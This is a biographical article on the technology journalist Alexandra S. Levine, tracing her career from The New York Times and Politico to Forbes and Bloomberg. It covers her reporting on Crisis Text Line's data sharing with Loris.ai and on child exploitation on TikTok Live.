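# Alexandra S. Levine, technology journalist: from Politico's Morning Tech to Forbes and Bloomberg

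## Education, first reporting jobs and The New York Times, to 2019

Alexandra S. Levine is an American journalist who writes about technology companies, especially about online privacy, children's safety on social media, and TikTok. After three years at The New York Times, she moved in March 2019 to Politico, a politics and policy news organisation, where she wrote Morning Tech, its weekday newsletter on technology policy. By early February 2022 she had joined the business magazine Forbes, as Ahmed reported in *Levine departs Politico for Forbes* (2022). Bloomberg News hired her to cover TikTok from 21 October 2024, according to the staff announcement that Roush (2024) printed in *Bloomberg taps reporters to cover TikTok and Meta*.

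Levine's beat moved from New York City to technology policy and eventually to a single company. Her byline is easy to confuse with that of Alexandra Sternlicht, who covers technology for Fortune and has also written about TikTok. Like Levine, Sternlicht studied at the University of Pennsylvania and worked at both Forbes and the Times, according to her Fortune staff page, *Alexandra Sternlicht*.

ByteDance, a Chinese company, founded the short-video app TikTok and owned it throughout Levine's time at Forbes. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred parts of the American business to a new US company, which took over protecting American users' data and moderating content, as Bloomberg reported in *TikTok Completes Spinoff to Operate in US* (2026). In content moderation, people or software review what users post and remove what breaks the rules. It is part of what the industry calls trust and safety,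 a platform's own work to protect its users from abuse, fraud and harmful content.

### From finance and comedy to Columbia

Levine earned a bachelor's degree in English at the University of Pennsylvania. She knew she wanted to write but not in what form, and she tried a lot of comedy writing during and after college. She worked in finance for two years and pursued comedy in her off hours. She then applied to journalism school, and in 2014 she was in the yearlong master's program at Columbia.

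Levine gave this account to Talia Bloch for *In Profile*, which is also the main source for Levine's views on reporting. Bloch wrote it while Levine was at the Times and after the #MeToo movement had begun, so in about 2018. A fellowship programme published the piece about one of its own former fellows, and much of it concerns what the programme did for her, which is a reason to read it with some care.

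Levine saw a lot of overlap between journalism and comedy, since many comedy shows now carry serious news. She chose journalism because, she told Bloch, "there is more social impact involved". At the Times she still put jokes into her column when the subject allowed, and on the side she ghostwrote wedding toasts and other speeches under the name "The Toastess".

### The FASPE fellowship

The programme was the Fellowships at Auschwitz for the Study of Professional Ethics (FASPE). It takes fellows to sites of Nazi crimes in Germany and Poland, and uses the conduct of professionals at the time to examine how their counterparts should act now. Journalists study how the press of the day responded. Fellows in business and law travel on parallel programmes, and Levine found the discussions across professions invaluable.

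She heard of FASPE in the autumn of 2014, when she had done almost no reporting outside school. Her classes at Columbia taught ethics through hypotheticals, and she wondered how she could know what to do about dilemmas she had never faced. She became a fellow in 2015. The journalists' most pressing conversations that year were about Rolling Stone's discredited 2014 article on a campus rape, and about how to interview a trauma survivor properly while still checking the facts, which she had to do herself within months.

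She named two lessons that went beyond rules of conduct. The first was to look at the perpetrator as well as the victim. The second was that, although a journalist's job is to document, people's reasons for wanting to destroy a record or to forget can be as much of a story as the one she came to write.

### The Village Voice: a conversion therapy group and its founder

Before FASPE, Levine had been working on a story for The Village Voice, the New York weekly, about a clinic in Jersey City that offered to turn gay men straight. Most of her reporting was about young men whom the treatment had harmed. When she came back, she decided she was missing half the story: who had created the clinic, why, and what exactly he was doing there. She told Bloch that she did not equate the clinic's founder with a Nazi perpetrator.

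The Village Voice's *Jew v. Gay*, published on 9 June 2015, matches her description in its location, the founder who refused an interview and the former colleagues who talked. It covers JONAH (Jews Offering New Alternatives for Healing), which four former clients and two of their parents were suing for consumer fraud with the help of the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil liberties nonprofit. No one had tried that claim against conversion therapists before. A finding of fraud could end the service altogether, whereas a therapist who loses a malpractice suit pays compensation but may carry on.

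Mathew Shurka, a former client who chose not to join the suit, said he saw four therapists in five years, starting at sixteen, and gave up after a single session at JONAH itself. Ben Unger, a plaintiff, said a life coach told him to beat a pillow as though it were his mother. He said he hit it with a tennis racquet until his hand bled, and did not speak to his mother for months afterwards.

About halfway through, the article turns to Arthur Goldberg, JONAH's co-founder, and to the reporting that Levine credits to FASPE. Prosecutors accused Goldberg of orchestrating the sale of more than $2 billion in bogus municipal bonds while he was a senior executive at an investment bank. He pleaded guilty to three counts of mail fraud and went to federal prison. Two former colleagues described his character and the jobs lost because of his scheme. Allen Kone spoke under his own name. The other colleague,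 who stayed anonymous, gave the harshest quotations, and readers can't judge that person's motives beyond the evident anger.

According to Bloch, the director refused Levine's repeated requests for an interview. The printed article portrays him a little more sympathetically. Goldberg told a Voice reporter to leave JONAH's offices, calling her presence "absolutely inappropriate and out of line", but he later answered a few questions by email through his lawyer and said that he had never taken a salary from the group. The article explains his motive by saying that he and his wife founded JONAH with another couple after both couples' sons had come out as gay. It also includes an argument from JONAH's lawyer, Charles LiMandri, that the group only helped clients towards goals they had set for themselves.

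Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist at Columbia who sided with neither camp in the piece, worried that the fraud strategy could spread. Most kinds of psychotherapy grew out of clinical experience and lack firm evidence that they work, so opponents of any unpopular therapy could use the same strategy to shut it down.

On 25 June a jury found that JONAH had committed consumer fraud and awarded $72,400 to five plaintiffs, Benaim reported in *Gay-to-straight conversion therapy group committed consumer fraud, jury finds* (2015). The trial had opened on 3 June, before the Voice published the article, and nothing suggests that it affected the outcome.

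### The Forward: a death and a 24-hour deadline

By July Levine was working at the Forward, a newspaper for Jewish Americans. On 20 July Faigy Mayer, 30, who had left the strictly Orthodox Hasidic community she grew up in, died by suicide in Manhattan. The next day, a friend gave reporters the draft of an essay by Mayer attacking Hasidic life, according to JTA's *Former Hasid shared anti-Hasidic Judaism essay a week before killing herself* (2015).

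The Forward gave Levine 24 hours for the story because the paper was about to go to print. She objected that a story this complicated, with sources this raw, needed more time, but she lost the argument and worked for nearly the whole 24 hours. She told Bloch that she pointed out the gaps in her reporting when the piece was published.

The article partly bears her out. In The Forward's *Faigy Mayer's Brave Life and Shocking Death*, Levine wrote that some details of Mayer's childhood were difficult to confirm, that several friends had corroborated the key ones, and that the paper had been unable to reach Mayer's parents. She put this near the top, directly after a damaging remark that a friend attributed to the mother. This disclosure was honest, but it doesn't substitute for the parents' reply to the story's serious allegations about how the family treated Mayer. Most of those allegations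 come from that one friend, and at least one has no attribution. The chronology is also unclear. Levine writes in the first line that Mayer left her community in 2010, but later writes that she escaped it, "at least physically", earlier in 2015.

Levine found people who disagreed about what the death meant. Avi Shafran of Agudath Israel of America, an Orthodox organisation, objected to outsiders blaming Hasidic life and suggested that emptiness in Mayer's new secular life might have played a part. Shulem Deen, a writer who had himself left a Hasidic community, worried that someone in despair may see the sympathy the dead receive and conclude that dying is the only way to get the same. That concern applies to any coverage of a suicide, including this article. Looking back, Levine thought she could have done parts of the story better but had made the best of a bad situation.

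Little else she wrote for the paper was like it. The Forward's author page for her, *Alexandra Levine*, lists culture pieces on a rabbi's new talk show and a documentary about the philanthropist Julius Rosenwald, and a news story on a bill to make New York City pay for security in private schools. One article, about Eva Kor, who survived the Nazi doctor Josef Mengele's experiments on twins at Auschwitz, does come close to FASPE's subject.

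### New York Today

Levine then joined The New York Times's Metro desk, which covers the city. She spent three years there on New York Today, a weekday morning column also available by email, and occasionally wrote for the National, Travel and Style sections. The announcement of her next job, which Roush reprinted in *Politico hires Levine to write the Morning Tech newsletter* (2019), described her as "at the helm" of the column, but she shared it with Jonathan Wolfe at least in 2017 and early 2018, when editions named them both as columnists.

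The New York Times' *New York Today* (2017) for 14 April, Good Friday, illustrates the column's format. It opened with a visit to a Harlem hat shop, whose owner, Evetta Petty, explained what New Yorkers wear to church at Easter. The weather followed, then about fifteen headlines with links to the Times and to rivals such as the Daily News, events with times and prices, sports fixtures, transit and parking rules, and a closing item on Jackie Robinson's first game for the Brooklyn Dodgers seventy years earlier. The column stayed live from 6 a.m. until late morning. The forecast is comic too, recommending headgear for the sun and warning that Sunday's rain might dampen a bonnet. The edition is written as "we", so readers cannot tell from the page which of the two columnists visited the shop or made the joke. Levine and Wolfe (2017) share the byline on the 1 May 2017 edition of *New York Today*,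 about the city's new ferry.

The column sometimes covered policy in more depth than a roundup needs. After a snowstorm in early January 2018, The New York Times' *New York Today* told the history of Radio City Music Hall, including its owners' attempt to demolish it in 1978. The closing item explained the law that saved the building. New York had extended its landmarks law to interiors in 1973, but the city had never used it on the inside of a commercial building against the owner's wishes. The owners sued, and the city won. The column's schedule could also lead to small errors. The same edition first described the writer Daniel Okrent as a former editor of the Times, and about four hours later the paper corrected this to former public editor, a job that involves examining the paper's own journalism on behalf of its readers.

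Levine had to finish at the same time five days a week. She described balancing that deadline against accuracy and sensitivity as an ethical dilemma she thought about daily.

### Her rules for reporting

The other views Levine shared with Bloch also came from everyday reporting. For an item about the fountain in Washington Square Park, she interviewed a man who was giving out free hugs. Afterwards he asked her for money, and became angry when she explained that a journalist could not pay for an interview. She still refused, and said she would not have given him even 25 cents and then quoted him. Her reason was that a reporter who gives way on small things will find it easier to give way on big ones. The usual argument against paying sources is that money gives them a reason to say whatever earns it.

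She thought sources and information had become harder to access than ever, making it more important for a reporter to know her own rules than to have read an employer's handbook.

Staying out of public protests troubled her most. Her rule was that a journalist does not join a women's march or a demonstration against gun violence except to cover it. She said that in another job she would want to go, and would feel irresponsible as a citizen if she stayed home. But she thought that responsibly giving voice to other people's opinions could be at least as powerful as expressing her own. She also thought the question had become more urgent since her fellowship, now that politicians were calling the press an enemy and "fake news" had become a household term.

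At the time of the profile, she hoped to stay in local news and report more on health, medicine and science. She next covered technology policy at Politico.

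## Politico: Morning Tech, privacy and the Crisis Text Line investigation, 2019 to January 2022

Politico hired Levine in February 2019 for its Pro service, which sells policy news to people who work in policy. In a memo that Roush printed, its editor, Marty Kady, told staff that Levine would take over Morning Tech the next month from Cristiano Lima, who was becoming a Capitol Hill reporter for the technology team.

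### Morning Tech

Morning Tech went out at 6 a.m. every weekday, mostly to people who worked on technology policy. Its readership was much narrower than that of New York Today, which had given a whole city its weather and parking rules. Levine decided each day what to cover and how to present it, according to the University of North Carolina's Center on Technology Policy, which interviewed her for its podcast, TBD. In the interview, she talked about setting boundaries in a job that runs 24 hours a day.

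The beat was a change from the local and health reporting she had once hoped to do. A year into the job, she told Miller in *Alexandra S. Levine* (2020) that she had moved to Washington to cover technology, which she chose "above all else" because it had become so central to daily life. Apps and gadgets had changed her routines and how she dealt with other people, yet she still found much of what she used hard to understand. She hoped to inform readers while learning herself.

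Levine told Miller that new technology brought excitement about its possibilities and concern about the problems it might inadvertently create, and that her job was to report on both. She gave the examples of AI strengthening election security, drones helping after natural disasters, and telemedicine widening access to health care, but named no particular harm. That may be partly because of the setting. Miller ran a campaign called Digital Empowers at the charitable foundation of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and the interview was a friendly profile in which she also asked Levine to name her "wonder woman". Levine had moderated a panel at the foundation's 2019 summit, where she interviewed two female chief information officers.

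Much of the conversation was about women in the field. Levine had been struck by how few women covered technology in Washington, and cited a report that about 70% of technology reporters were men. That spring she had organised a gathering for women on the policy beat to share ideas and experience. She planned to teach a summer seminar for high school students on government, law and ethics in technology. Her main subject that year was how technology was shaping the presidential election.

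### The move to privacy

Levine left the newsletter for a beat of her own, most likely during 2021. She was still writing it when she discussed the Biden administration's technology agenda with the UNC Center on Technology Policy, so she changed beats no earlier than the end of 2020. By 18 January 2022, when OnePitch (2022) published a podcast interview with her about the pitches she receives, she was covering privacy and data in the United States and abroad. She had recently been following the debates over children's safety online and over AI tools such as facial recognition.

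Ten days after that interview appeared, Politico published her best-known story from those years, *Suicide hotline shares data with for-profit spinoff, raising ethical questions*. She returned to covering health by reporting on data sharing.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

Since 2013, trained volunteers at the American nonprofit Crisis Text Line have answered texts from people in crisis, free and at any hour. Software analyses the first messages and moves those who seem at greatest risk to the front of the queue. Levine reported that the organisation's archive held 219 million messages from 6.7 million conversations.

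In the opening of her article, reprinted in Mad in America's *Crisis Text Line Shares Data With For-Profit Spinoff, Raising Ethical Questions*, Levine wrote that Loris.ai, a company the helpline had helped create, used "a sliced and repackaged version" of that information to make and market customer service software. The helpline owned part of Loris, and the two had shared a chief executive for at least a year and a half. According to Silicon Republic's summary of her findings, Loris had pledged to give the helpline some of its revenue. It had not yet done so, and had paid the helpline only about $21,000, for office space.

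The fullest account of how this came about is *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), which the technology researcher danah boyd, a member of the helpline's board, published after Levine's story. The board needed money, and boyd says it turned down insurers and others who wanted to buy the data outright. Volunteers kept reporting that their crisis training also helped them at work, and the founder, Nancy Lublin, proposed a company that would sell similar training to employers. The board let her start the company, Loris, but kept a significant stake in it and the right to a board seat, and refused to give it full access to the helpline's systems. Loris got controlled access to data with identifying details removed, on terms based on those for academic researchers, and only to build models for training.

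Loris was formed on 16 November 2017 and licensed to use the data on 10 January 2018, according to public records cited in Reierson's (2024) *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"*. Its business then moved away from what the board had approved. A former employee told Mashable that Loris switched from training videos to customer service software in late 2018 (*How Crisis Text Line's former for-profit arm went from 'empathy training'*, 2022). In 2019 it started work on a browser extension that analysed the emotional tone of customers' messages and suggested replies. Loris called this the same idea in a different medium. Jamil Zaki, a Stanford psychologist who studies empathy, thought it "a little bit grandiose" to call more efficient customer service a mission to build empathy.

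Lublin had announced Loris to the press in February 2018, and VICE's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything* pointed out that some of the most alarming details had been public ever since. Tim Reierson, who wrote the commentary, had volunteered for the helpline from April 2020 until August 2021 and was already campaigning against the arrangement when Levine interviewed him. He said the helpline dismissed him for circulating a paper about his concerns. Its general counsel told Levine that Reierson had broken the code of conduct, which he denied. Levine questioned privacy experts and both organisations about the financial ties and the volunteers' complaints, then reported them to a national readership, most of whom had no idea Loris existed.

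### The dispute over consent and anonymity

Anyone who texted the helpline got an automatic reply that read "By texting further with us, you agree to our Terms", with a link to a long agreement, as Raicu describes in *Crisis Data*, a teaching case from Santa Clara University. The helpline maintained that every texter had therefore consented. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Levine that this might be legal consent but questioned whether it was "actual meaningful, emotional, fully understood consent". boyd sided with the critics on this point, writing that terms of service are not consent and that she had always advised colleagues to assume nobody would read them. Reierson told KNX in *Former 'Crisis Text Line' employee discusses company's data ethics controversy* that only one person he had texted with ever brought up the terms, and that person abandoned the conversation.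 He thought it would be inappropriate even to ask for consent at such a moment. If he is right, clearer wording can't solve the problem, and the only remedy is to restrict what the helpline does with the messages.

The second disagreement was about anonymity. The helpline said its software removed names, addresses, phone numbers, social media handles and other identifying details, and deliberately removed too much rather than too little. Experts told Levine that researchers had traced other supposedly anonymous records back to individuals. Even with the names removed from a long personal conversation, an acquaintance might recognise the situation it describes. Again boyd conceded the general point, writing that the helpline put researchers under contract because re-identification might still be possible after scrubbing. However, nobody produced a texter whom Loris or anyone else had identified.

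The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, was among the opponents who objected even to the use of anonymised conversations. Three days after Levine's story, it argued that making money from such conversations crosses an ethical line (EPIC, 2022). It also pointed out that in 2016 the helpline's website had called commercial use "gross" and ruled it out with the words "Never ever ever". According to Reierson, the helpline had removed that language by late July 2017, less than four months before Loris was created. This is the hardest part of the record for the helpline to explain, because people who texted or volunteered while that promise was on the website had a specific reason to believe that no company would use their words.

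Levine also reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which usually acts when a company misleads people about their data, has little authority over charities. Reierson later concluded that no law requires a nonprofit or a company to get consent before doing research on data it already holds, so the helpline's ethical standards were voluntary.

### The helpline's defence

The helpline at first defended its practices. On 29 January, the day after publication, it complained on Twitter that Politico had "cherry-picked and omitted information about our data privacy policies". In a longer reply, *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*, it said that it had never sold or shared personally identifiable data, that Loris was the only for-profit partner to receive scrubbed conversations, and that other companies got aggregate figures like those it published. It also argued that data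 saves lives, saying its triage software, built on more than 200 million messages, was 86% effective at spotting texters at imminent risk.

That last argument justifies using conversations inside the helpline, which few of the critics opposed, but does little to justify using them for customer service software. The charge of selective reporting is also weak on the central point, since the third sentence of Levine's article included the helpline's claim that the data was wholly anonymised. Some later coverage was less precise. KNX, for example, summarised Politico as reporting that the helpline shared "personal information".

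The helpline cited two endorsements, and neither covered Loris. The first was a 2018 letter in which EPIC called the helpline "a model steward of personal data". EPIC answered that it had written the letter to support the helpline's request for phone location data in emergencies, after a conversation about sharing data with academics. EPIC had not examined the helpline's systems, and the helpline had not mentioned Loris. The second was a 2019 paper in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, which the helpline presented as the findings of leading academics. The paper was about non-commercial research, and the helpline's chief data scientist co-wrote it.

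### The end of the agreement

Criticism grew over the weekend. On Monday 31 January, Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wrote as a single commissioner to ask the helpline to end the arrangement "to preserve the integrity of mental health hotlines". The helpline ended it that evening, Hagerty reported in Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*. The FCC helps to run the separate national suicide prevention line.

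Crisis Text Line credited its community's concerns in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) and did not mention Carr. It said it had asked Loris to delete the data, had added a plain summary to the top of its terms, and would test better ways of asking for consent. The next day boyd wrote of her vote to create Loris: "Knowing what I know now, I would not have."

The same announcement disclosed in a parenthesis that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020. According to boyd, employees raised grave concerns about the organisation in June 2020, and the board then froze the agreement and put off a decision on it until 2022. The helpline had fired Lublin in the meantime. Levine's present-tense headline was therefore accurate about the contract but, by the helpline's account, out of date about the data. Her story still ended an agreement that the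 board could have revived, and boyd said the criticism had changed the board's priorities.

Shout, a British text line that uses Crisis Text Line's technology, told the BBC that its data had never gone to Loris (*Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*).

### What became of the data and the software

A request to delete the conversations does not by itself undo what a company has learned from them. VICE noted that neither Crisis Text Line nor Loris had said whether Loris would keep selling products it had already built. Loris stayed in business, and Mashable reported in mid-February that the company had only just removed its marketing about the helpline.

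It is unclear how much Loris's software relied on texters' conversations, because the company gave incompatible accounts. In August 2021 it advertised that intelligence "drawn from analysing nearly 200 million messages" was at the core of its AI. It told Levine that the AI had since "evolved" to include data from online shopping and other businesses. After her story, it told Mashable that it had never used texters' language to develop the software, only counsellors' techniques and choice of words. The former employee supported the later version, recalling that a colleague was frustrated at having to use the helpline's data because it wasn't useful. Loris had a commercial reason to exaggerate the connection before January 2022 and a strong reason to play it down afterwards, but the employee's account makes it more likely that the data mattered more to Loris's marketing than to its product.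 If so, the privacy harm was smaller, but there was also much less reason to share the conversations.

Dena Trujillo, the helpline's later chief executive, wrote in *Response From Crisis Text Line* (2025) that it cut all ties with Loris in 2022, required Loris to return or delete the data, and never gained financially. She did not say whether Loris had confirmed the deletion. She disclosed that she had earlier worked for Omidyar Network, an investor in Loris. She also wrote that an institutional review board, which checks the ethics of research on people, has overseen the helpline's own studies since 2023.

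### Regulators and the ethics committee

Carr went further on 22 March 2022 and asked the FTC to investigate how the helpline had obtained consent. The Benton Institute's summary of Politico's report on his request described the data sharing as a former practice. Lieff Cabraser, a plaintiffs' law firm, advertised that it was looking into the matter. No FTC case or lawsuit over the arrangement appears to have followed. The FTC's limited authority over charities may be part of the reason, though it would not have protected Loris, a for-profit company.

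Levine, by then at Forbes, returned to the story on 24 February. She reported that the helpline had left its data ethics committee "out of the loop" about Loris. Megan Ranney, a doctor on the committee, was among those who said so. Seven members of the committee had co-written the 2019 paper that the helpline had used in its defence. By the time they submitted it, Loris, the helpline's commercial spin-off, had been operating for months. The paper did not mention Loris, though it reported that the helpline had considered creating a spin-off company to share research data and decided against it.

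Reierson had published an open letter criticising the paper in November 2021, but the journal did not receive it until February 2022, after Levine's story. The editors invited him to write a shorter commentary, which they published on 30 December 2024. The journal's editor, Gunther Eysenbach, defended the paper in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (2025). He pointed out that ethics boards routinely waive consent for research on de-identified data, and that the paper had required such a board's approval. But he thought the helpline's main mistake was perhaps to promise that no company would get the data and then change course, assuming that people who accept academic research would also accept commercial use. The journal found no grounds for a retraction and published a correction setting out the authors' ties to the helpline and to Loris.

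## Forbes: children's safety on TikTok, 2022 to 2024

Levine's title at Forbes was senior writer for technology and innovation, according to Ahmed's announcement of 2 February 2022. Her articles there are labeled "Forbes Staff", which distinguishes them from those by outside contributors. Her first big investigation of TikTok was about children, and she later reported at length on how the app handled its users' data.

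### The TikTok Live investigation

On 27 April 2022 Forbes published Levine's *How TikTok Live Became 'A Strip Club Filled With 15-Year-Olds'*. She had reviewed hundreds of broadcasts on TikTok Live, where users stream video in real time and viewers type comments. She found that adult men regularly used the comments to coax teenage girls into sexualised behaviour, and paid those who went along with it. The comparison in the headline came from Leah Plunkett of Harvard Law School.

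Most of the money moved through TikTok's own gift system. A viewer buys virtual coins with real money and spends them on a gift, which appears on the stream as something like a plush toy or a flower, so nothing on the screen looks like a payment. The streamer can redeem gifts for cash, and TikTok keeps a share, which employees put at 50% in messages that Utah later quoted in court.

TikTok's rules at the time should have prevented most of this. Users had to be 16 to host a livestream and 18 to send or receive gifts. But TikTok relied largely on the birth dates users entered to determine their ages. In a complaint against TikTok's owner, ByteDance, the Hawaii Attorney General (2025) alleged that children could easily create accounts that let them pass as adults.

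Software that looks for banned words or images also has difficulty with livestreams. Some of the requests Levine saw were explicit, but viewers disguised others in language that seems harmless out of context. Moderators also have little time to act, since the harm may be over before anyone reviews the stream. In June 2021, ten months before the article, a senior TikTok employee wrote that "we have very limited options to protect minors from live content", according to the Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Unsealed Redaction Highlights* (2025), a list of passages from the state's complaint that TikTok had tried to keep secret. The employee said TikTok could not restrict streams by age or show warning screens, and suggested considering a block on Live for everyone aged 13 to 15. Utah believes that TikTok never imposed one.

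Levine's method could show that the practice was common enough for a reporter to find repeatedly. Only TikTok had the information needed to count the children involved or prove a particular streamer's age.

### Section 230

The article also discussed why a company could earn money from such exchanges with so little legal risk. This was largely because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law under which an online service is not treated as the publisher of what its users post. People harmed by a post can usually sue its author but not the platform. The law does not protect platforms from federal criminal charges.

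Mary Graw Leary, a law professor and former federal prosecutor, told Levine that platforms could get away with, and even profit from, harms that might get a brick-and-mortar business sued. A club owner who put minors on a stage and took a cut of the audience's tips could hardly blame the audience, but a platform can argue that the streamer and the viewers supplied everything objectionable. Leary thought this distinction made no sense, because the harms online were at least as bad.

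Supporters of Section 230 reply that without it, platforms would delete large amounts of lawful speech to avoid being sued. This is a serious objection to making TikTok liable for every comment on a livestream. It is a weaker objection to making TikTok liable for its own payment system or age checks, which is the approach the states took when they sued.

### What TikTok found when it looked

In October 2024, fourteen attorneys general sued TikTok after an investigation of more than two years. NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reviewed redacted parts of one of the complaints and learned that TikTok had investigated Live internally after Levine's story. *Inside the TikTok documents* (2024), NPR's report as carried by Michigan Public, states that the company found a "high" number of underage streamers receiving gifts or coins for stripping, some as young as 15. In another internal document, TikTok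 instructed moderators not to act on reports of underage users unless the user's profile gave an age of 13 or younger.

Many more details came from Utah's complaint over TikTok Live. TikTok had classed material in it as confidential business records or trade secrets, and 28 of the 176 paragraphs were largely blacked out, according to Route Fifty's *New court records claim TikTok knew its LIVE feature was used to* (2025). In December 2024 a state judge, Coral Sanchez, ordered the release of most of this material. She left ten paragraphs redacted, mostly because they included creators' earnings. Utah filed the less redacted version on 3 January 2025, and Levine, who had moved to Bloomberg by then, covered it.

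According to the filing, the internal investigation was called Project Meramec. The filing also included figures that a reporter could not have obtained from outside the company. In January 2022 alone, 112,000 users in TikTok's "L1" category, ages 13 to 15, hosted livestreams. Route Fifty compared this with a minimum age of 18, but TikTok did not adopt that limit until later in 2022. The earlier minimum was 16, so these users were still too young.

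The age category matters as much as the count. It is not clear whether TikTok assigned it from the birth dates users gave, which would mean the age limit for hosts did not work, or from its own estimate of their age, which would mean the company could spot children who lied and still let them broadcast. Either would be worse for TikTok than the familiar explanation that teenagers lie about their age.

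Utah also alleged that these children received a significant number of direct messages from adults. It said that TikTok recorded a million gifts from "transactional gifting" in January 2022, and that much of the revenue came from sexual content. TikTok's employees had written that the recommendation algorithm for Live "prefers feeds with gifts", so a stream that drew payments for sexual behaviour would also draw more viewers.

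Other passages concerned money laundering. In 2021 TikTok had started Project Jupiter to investigate suspicions that organised criminals were using gifts to launder money, and it found people selling drugs and running frauds on Live. Before 2022 TikTok did not verify the identity of anyone using the payment system. Even afterwards, users could avoid the checks by depositing less than $5,000 or withdrawing less than $1,000 in coins a day. Employees also worried that passing money between users required a licence that TikTok did not have. Like the problems in Levine's article, these arose from a payment system that let strangers send each other money with very few checks.

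TikTok has answered all this in much the same way. Its spokesman Alex Haurek criticised NPR for reporting material under a court seal and said that it "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. The company made the same complaint about Utah's filing in KSL's *Utah accuses TikTok of knowing about risks to children*, and pointed to its default protections for teenagers, parental controls and strict requirements for livestreaming. Katie Hass, who directs Utah's consumer protection division, called the safety features "window dressing". TikTok has a point about context, since the state chose the quotations and the public can read only fragments of most of the documents, but it is hard to see what context would make 112,000 underage hosts in a month acceptable.

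### The Utah case

Utah has two lawsuits against TikTok, and news reports sometimes confuse them. The first, from October 2023, alleges that TikTok misrepresented its safety and used algorithms that encourage addictive use by children. In the second, filed on 3 June 2024 and focused on TikTok Live, the Utah Attorney General (2024) accused TikTok of profiting from "manipulative design features" that contribute to the exploitation of children. The state also alleged that TikTok "operates in part like a virtual strip club", an image very close to Levine's headline. According to KSL, though, the evidence came from documents that Utah had obtained in the first lawsuit.

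In February 2025, Sanchez rejected all three of TikTok's arguments for dismissing the Live case, according to KSL's *Lawsuit alleging TikTok allows for the sexual exploitation of minors can advance*. TikTok said that Utah's courts had no jurisdiction over it, but Sanchez answered that it directed its business at Utah residents and made money from them. TikTok also said that consumer protection law could not apply to a free service, but she held that users pay with their attention and personal data. Its third argument, which Leary had complained about, was that federal law protects a publisher of other people's content. Sanchez found that this protection didn't apply because Utah was trying "to hold TikTok liable for its own conduct".

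Her ruling let the case continue without deciding whether the allegations were true. Other courts have since taken a similar view. In November 2025 Nevada's Supreme Court held that Section 230 gives platforms no blanket immunity when a state accuses them of designing a harmful product, according to the Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Prevails Against TikTok at Nevada Supreme Court*. Minnesota, whose suit also covers Live and its virtual currency, defeated TikTok's motion to dismiss in March 2026. Leary's description of Section 230 still holds for what users post, but the law has not stopped these states' suits from proceeding.

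As of late 2026, the Live case appears to be unresolved, with no trial date announced. MLex's *TikTok gets June 2027 trial date on Utah addictive design claims* (2026) reported a date of 7 June 2027, but those claims match the 2023 lawsuit. Utah could also settle, as Alabama did in September 2026 in TikTok's first settlement with a state over teenagers' safety. According to Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Alabama gets $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general reach their own agreements. Jones (2026), in *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims*, gives the threshold as 40 others. Keller considers TikTok's promised changes to its app weak compared with those Meta made in a similar deal.

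### How much of this came from the article

The best evidence that Levine's story changed something inside TikTok is Utah's complaint, which says the company conducted the Project Meramec investigation "in response to the Forbes article". NPR's account of the other states' case also puts the start of the investigation after the story, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the states may have relied on the same TikTok documents.

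The dates also make it unclear how far Levine's article prompted the investigation. It came out on 27 April, and TikTok presented the results of Project Meramec at an internal "Safety Summit" in May. Elsewhere in the complaint, Utah places the investigation in "early 2022", and the figures are from January. TikTok may have worked very quickly with data it already had, perhaps starting when Levine asked for comment. Or it may have already begun some of the work and made it a formal investigation because of the article. The article probably at least made the work more urgent.

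The evidence for the article's other effects is weaker. In May 2022 TikTok assessed how "valuable" its younger hosts were before deciding whether to raise the minimum age from 16 to 18. It counted 384,833 hosts aged 16 or 17, who had streamed for more than seven million minutes. Utah says only that this assessment came after the article. TikTok raised the age limit that November, and the article may well have contributed, but the unsealed passages contain no statement that it did. Utah also describes an internal study from December 2023 as "following" the article, but the study came twenty months later. It found that minors were still more likely than adults to reach high-risk streams, and that some hosts were still minors more than a year after the higher limit took effect.

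The Forbes article contributed to the states' lawsuits but did not cause them. Several states cited the Forbes reporting in their complaints, according to The Star's *TikTok's live video feature 'groomed' minors, Utah AG claims* (2025), and Hawaii named Levine in a footnote. However, a group of attorneys general had announced an investigation of TikTok in early March 2022, almost two months before the article appeared. The states could also demand internal records, which no reporter can do. Levine's work gave them a well-documented example and very likely helped make Live a separate subject in the litigation.

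### Moderator training at Teleperformance

Levine's next investigation of child safety at TikTok was about content moderators. TikTok outsources much of its moderation to companies including Teleperformance, a French contractor. On 4 August 2022 she reported that former Teleperformance workers said their training had included uncensored images of child sexual abuse. One of them had been assigned to a project to train TikTok's AI to recognise the worst content on the app.

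Whitney Turner, who had worked on the TikTok programme in El Paso, Texas, described a shared spreadsheet of content that broke TikTok's rules. She and other former employees said it held hundreds of images of children who were naked or being abused. Some people on unrelated projects could not open the file, but the former workers alleged that hundreds of others at both companies had access as recently as that summer.

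Such a file may have been created because moderators and software both need examples to learn from. But American law makes it a crime to possess these images and has no exception for training staff. A company that finds them on its service has to report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. The company may keep copies under tight security for a limited time to help investigators. A training file that hundreds of people could open would be very hard to reconcile with those rules. Every viewing also further violates the child's privacy.

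Both companies denied the central claim. Teleperformance said that it did not use videos with explicit child abuse in training, but the allegation also covered still images. TikTok said that its training materials had strict access controls and contained no visual examples of child abuse at all, which contradicts the former workers' account.

The law that makes the allegation so serious also applies to journalists, so they cannot ask a source for the file to check the claim. The story therefore depended heavily on similar accounts from several former workers. Teleperformance later had an audit, and a shareholder lawsuit cited Levine's report, but the citation added no new evidence about what was in the spreadsheet. In the TikTok Live case, by contrast, the states obtained the company's own records and could test what Levine had reported.

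## TikTok's data, AI fakes and the move to Bloomberg, 2023 to 2026

Levine relied on public livestreams and former contractors for her first TikTok investigations. In 2023, current employees talked to her and she obtained internal records, which she used in three Forbes reports on how much TikTok's Chinese owner could see and control.

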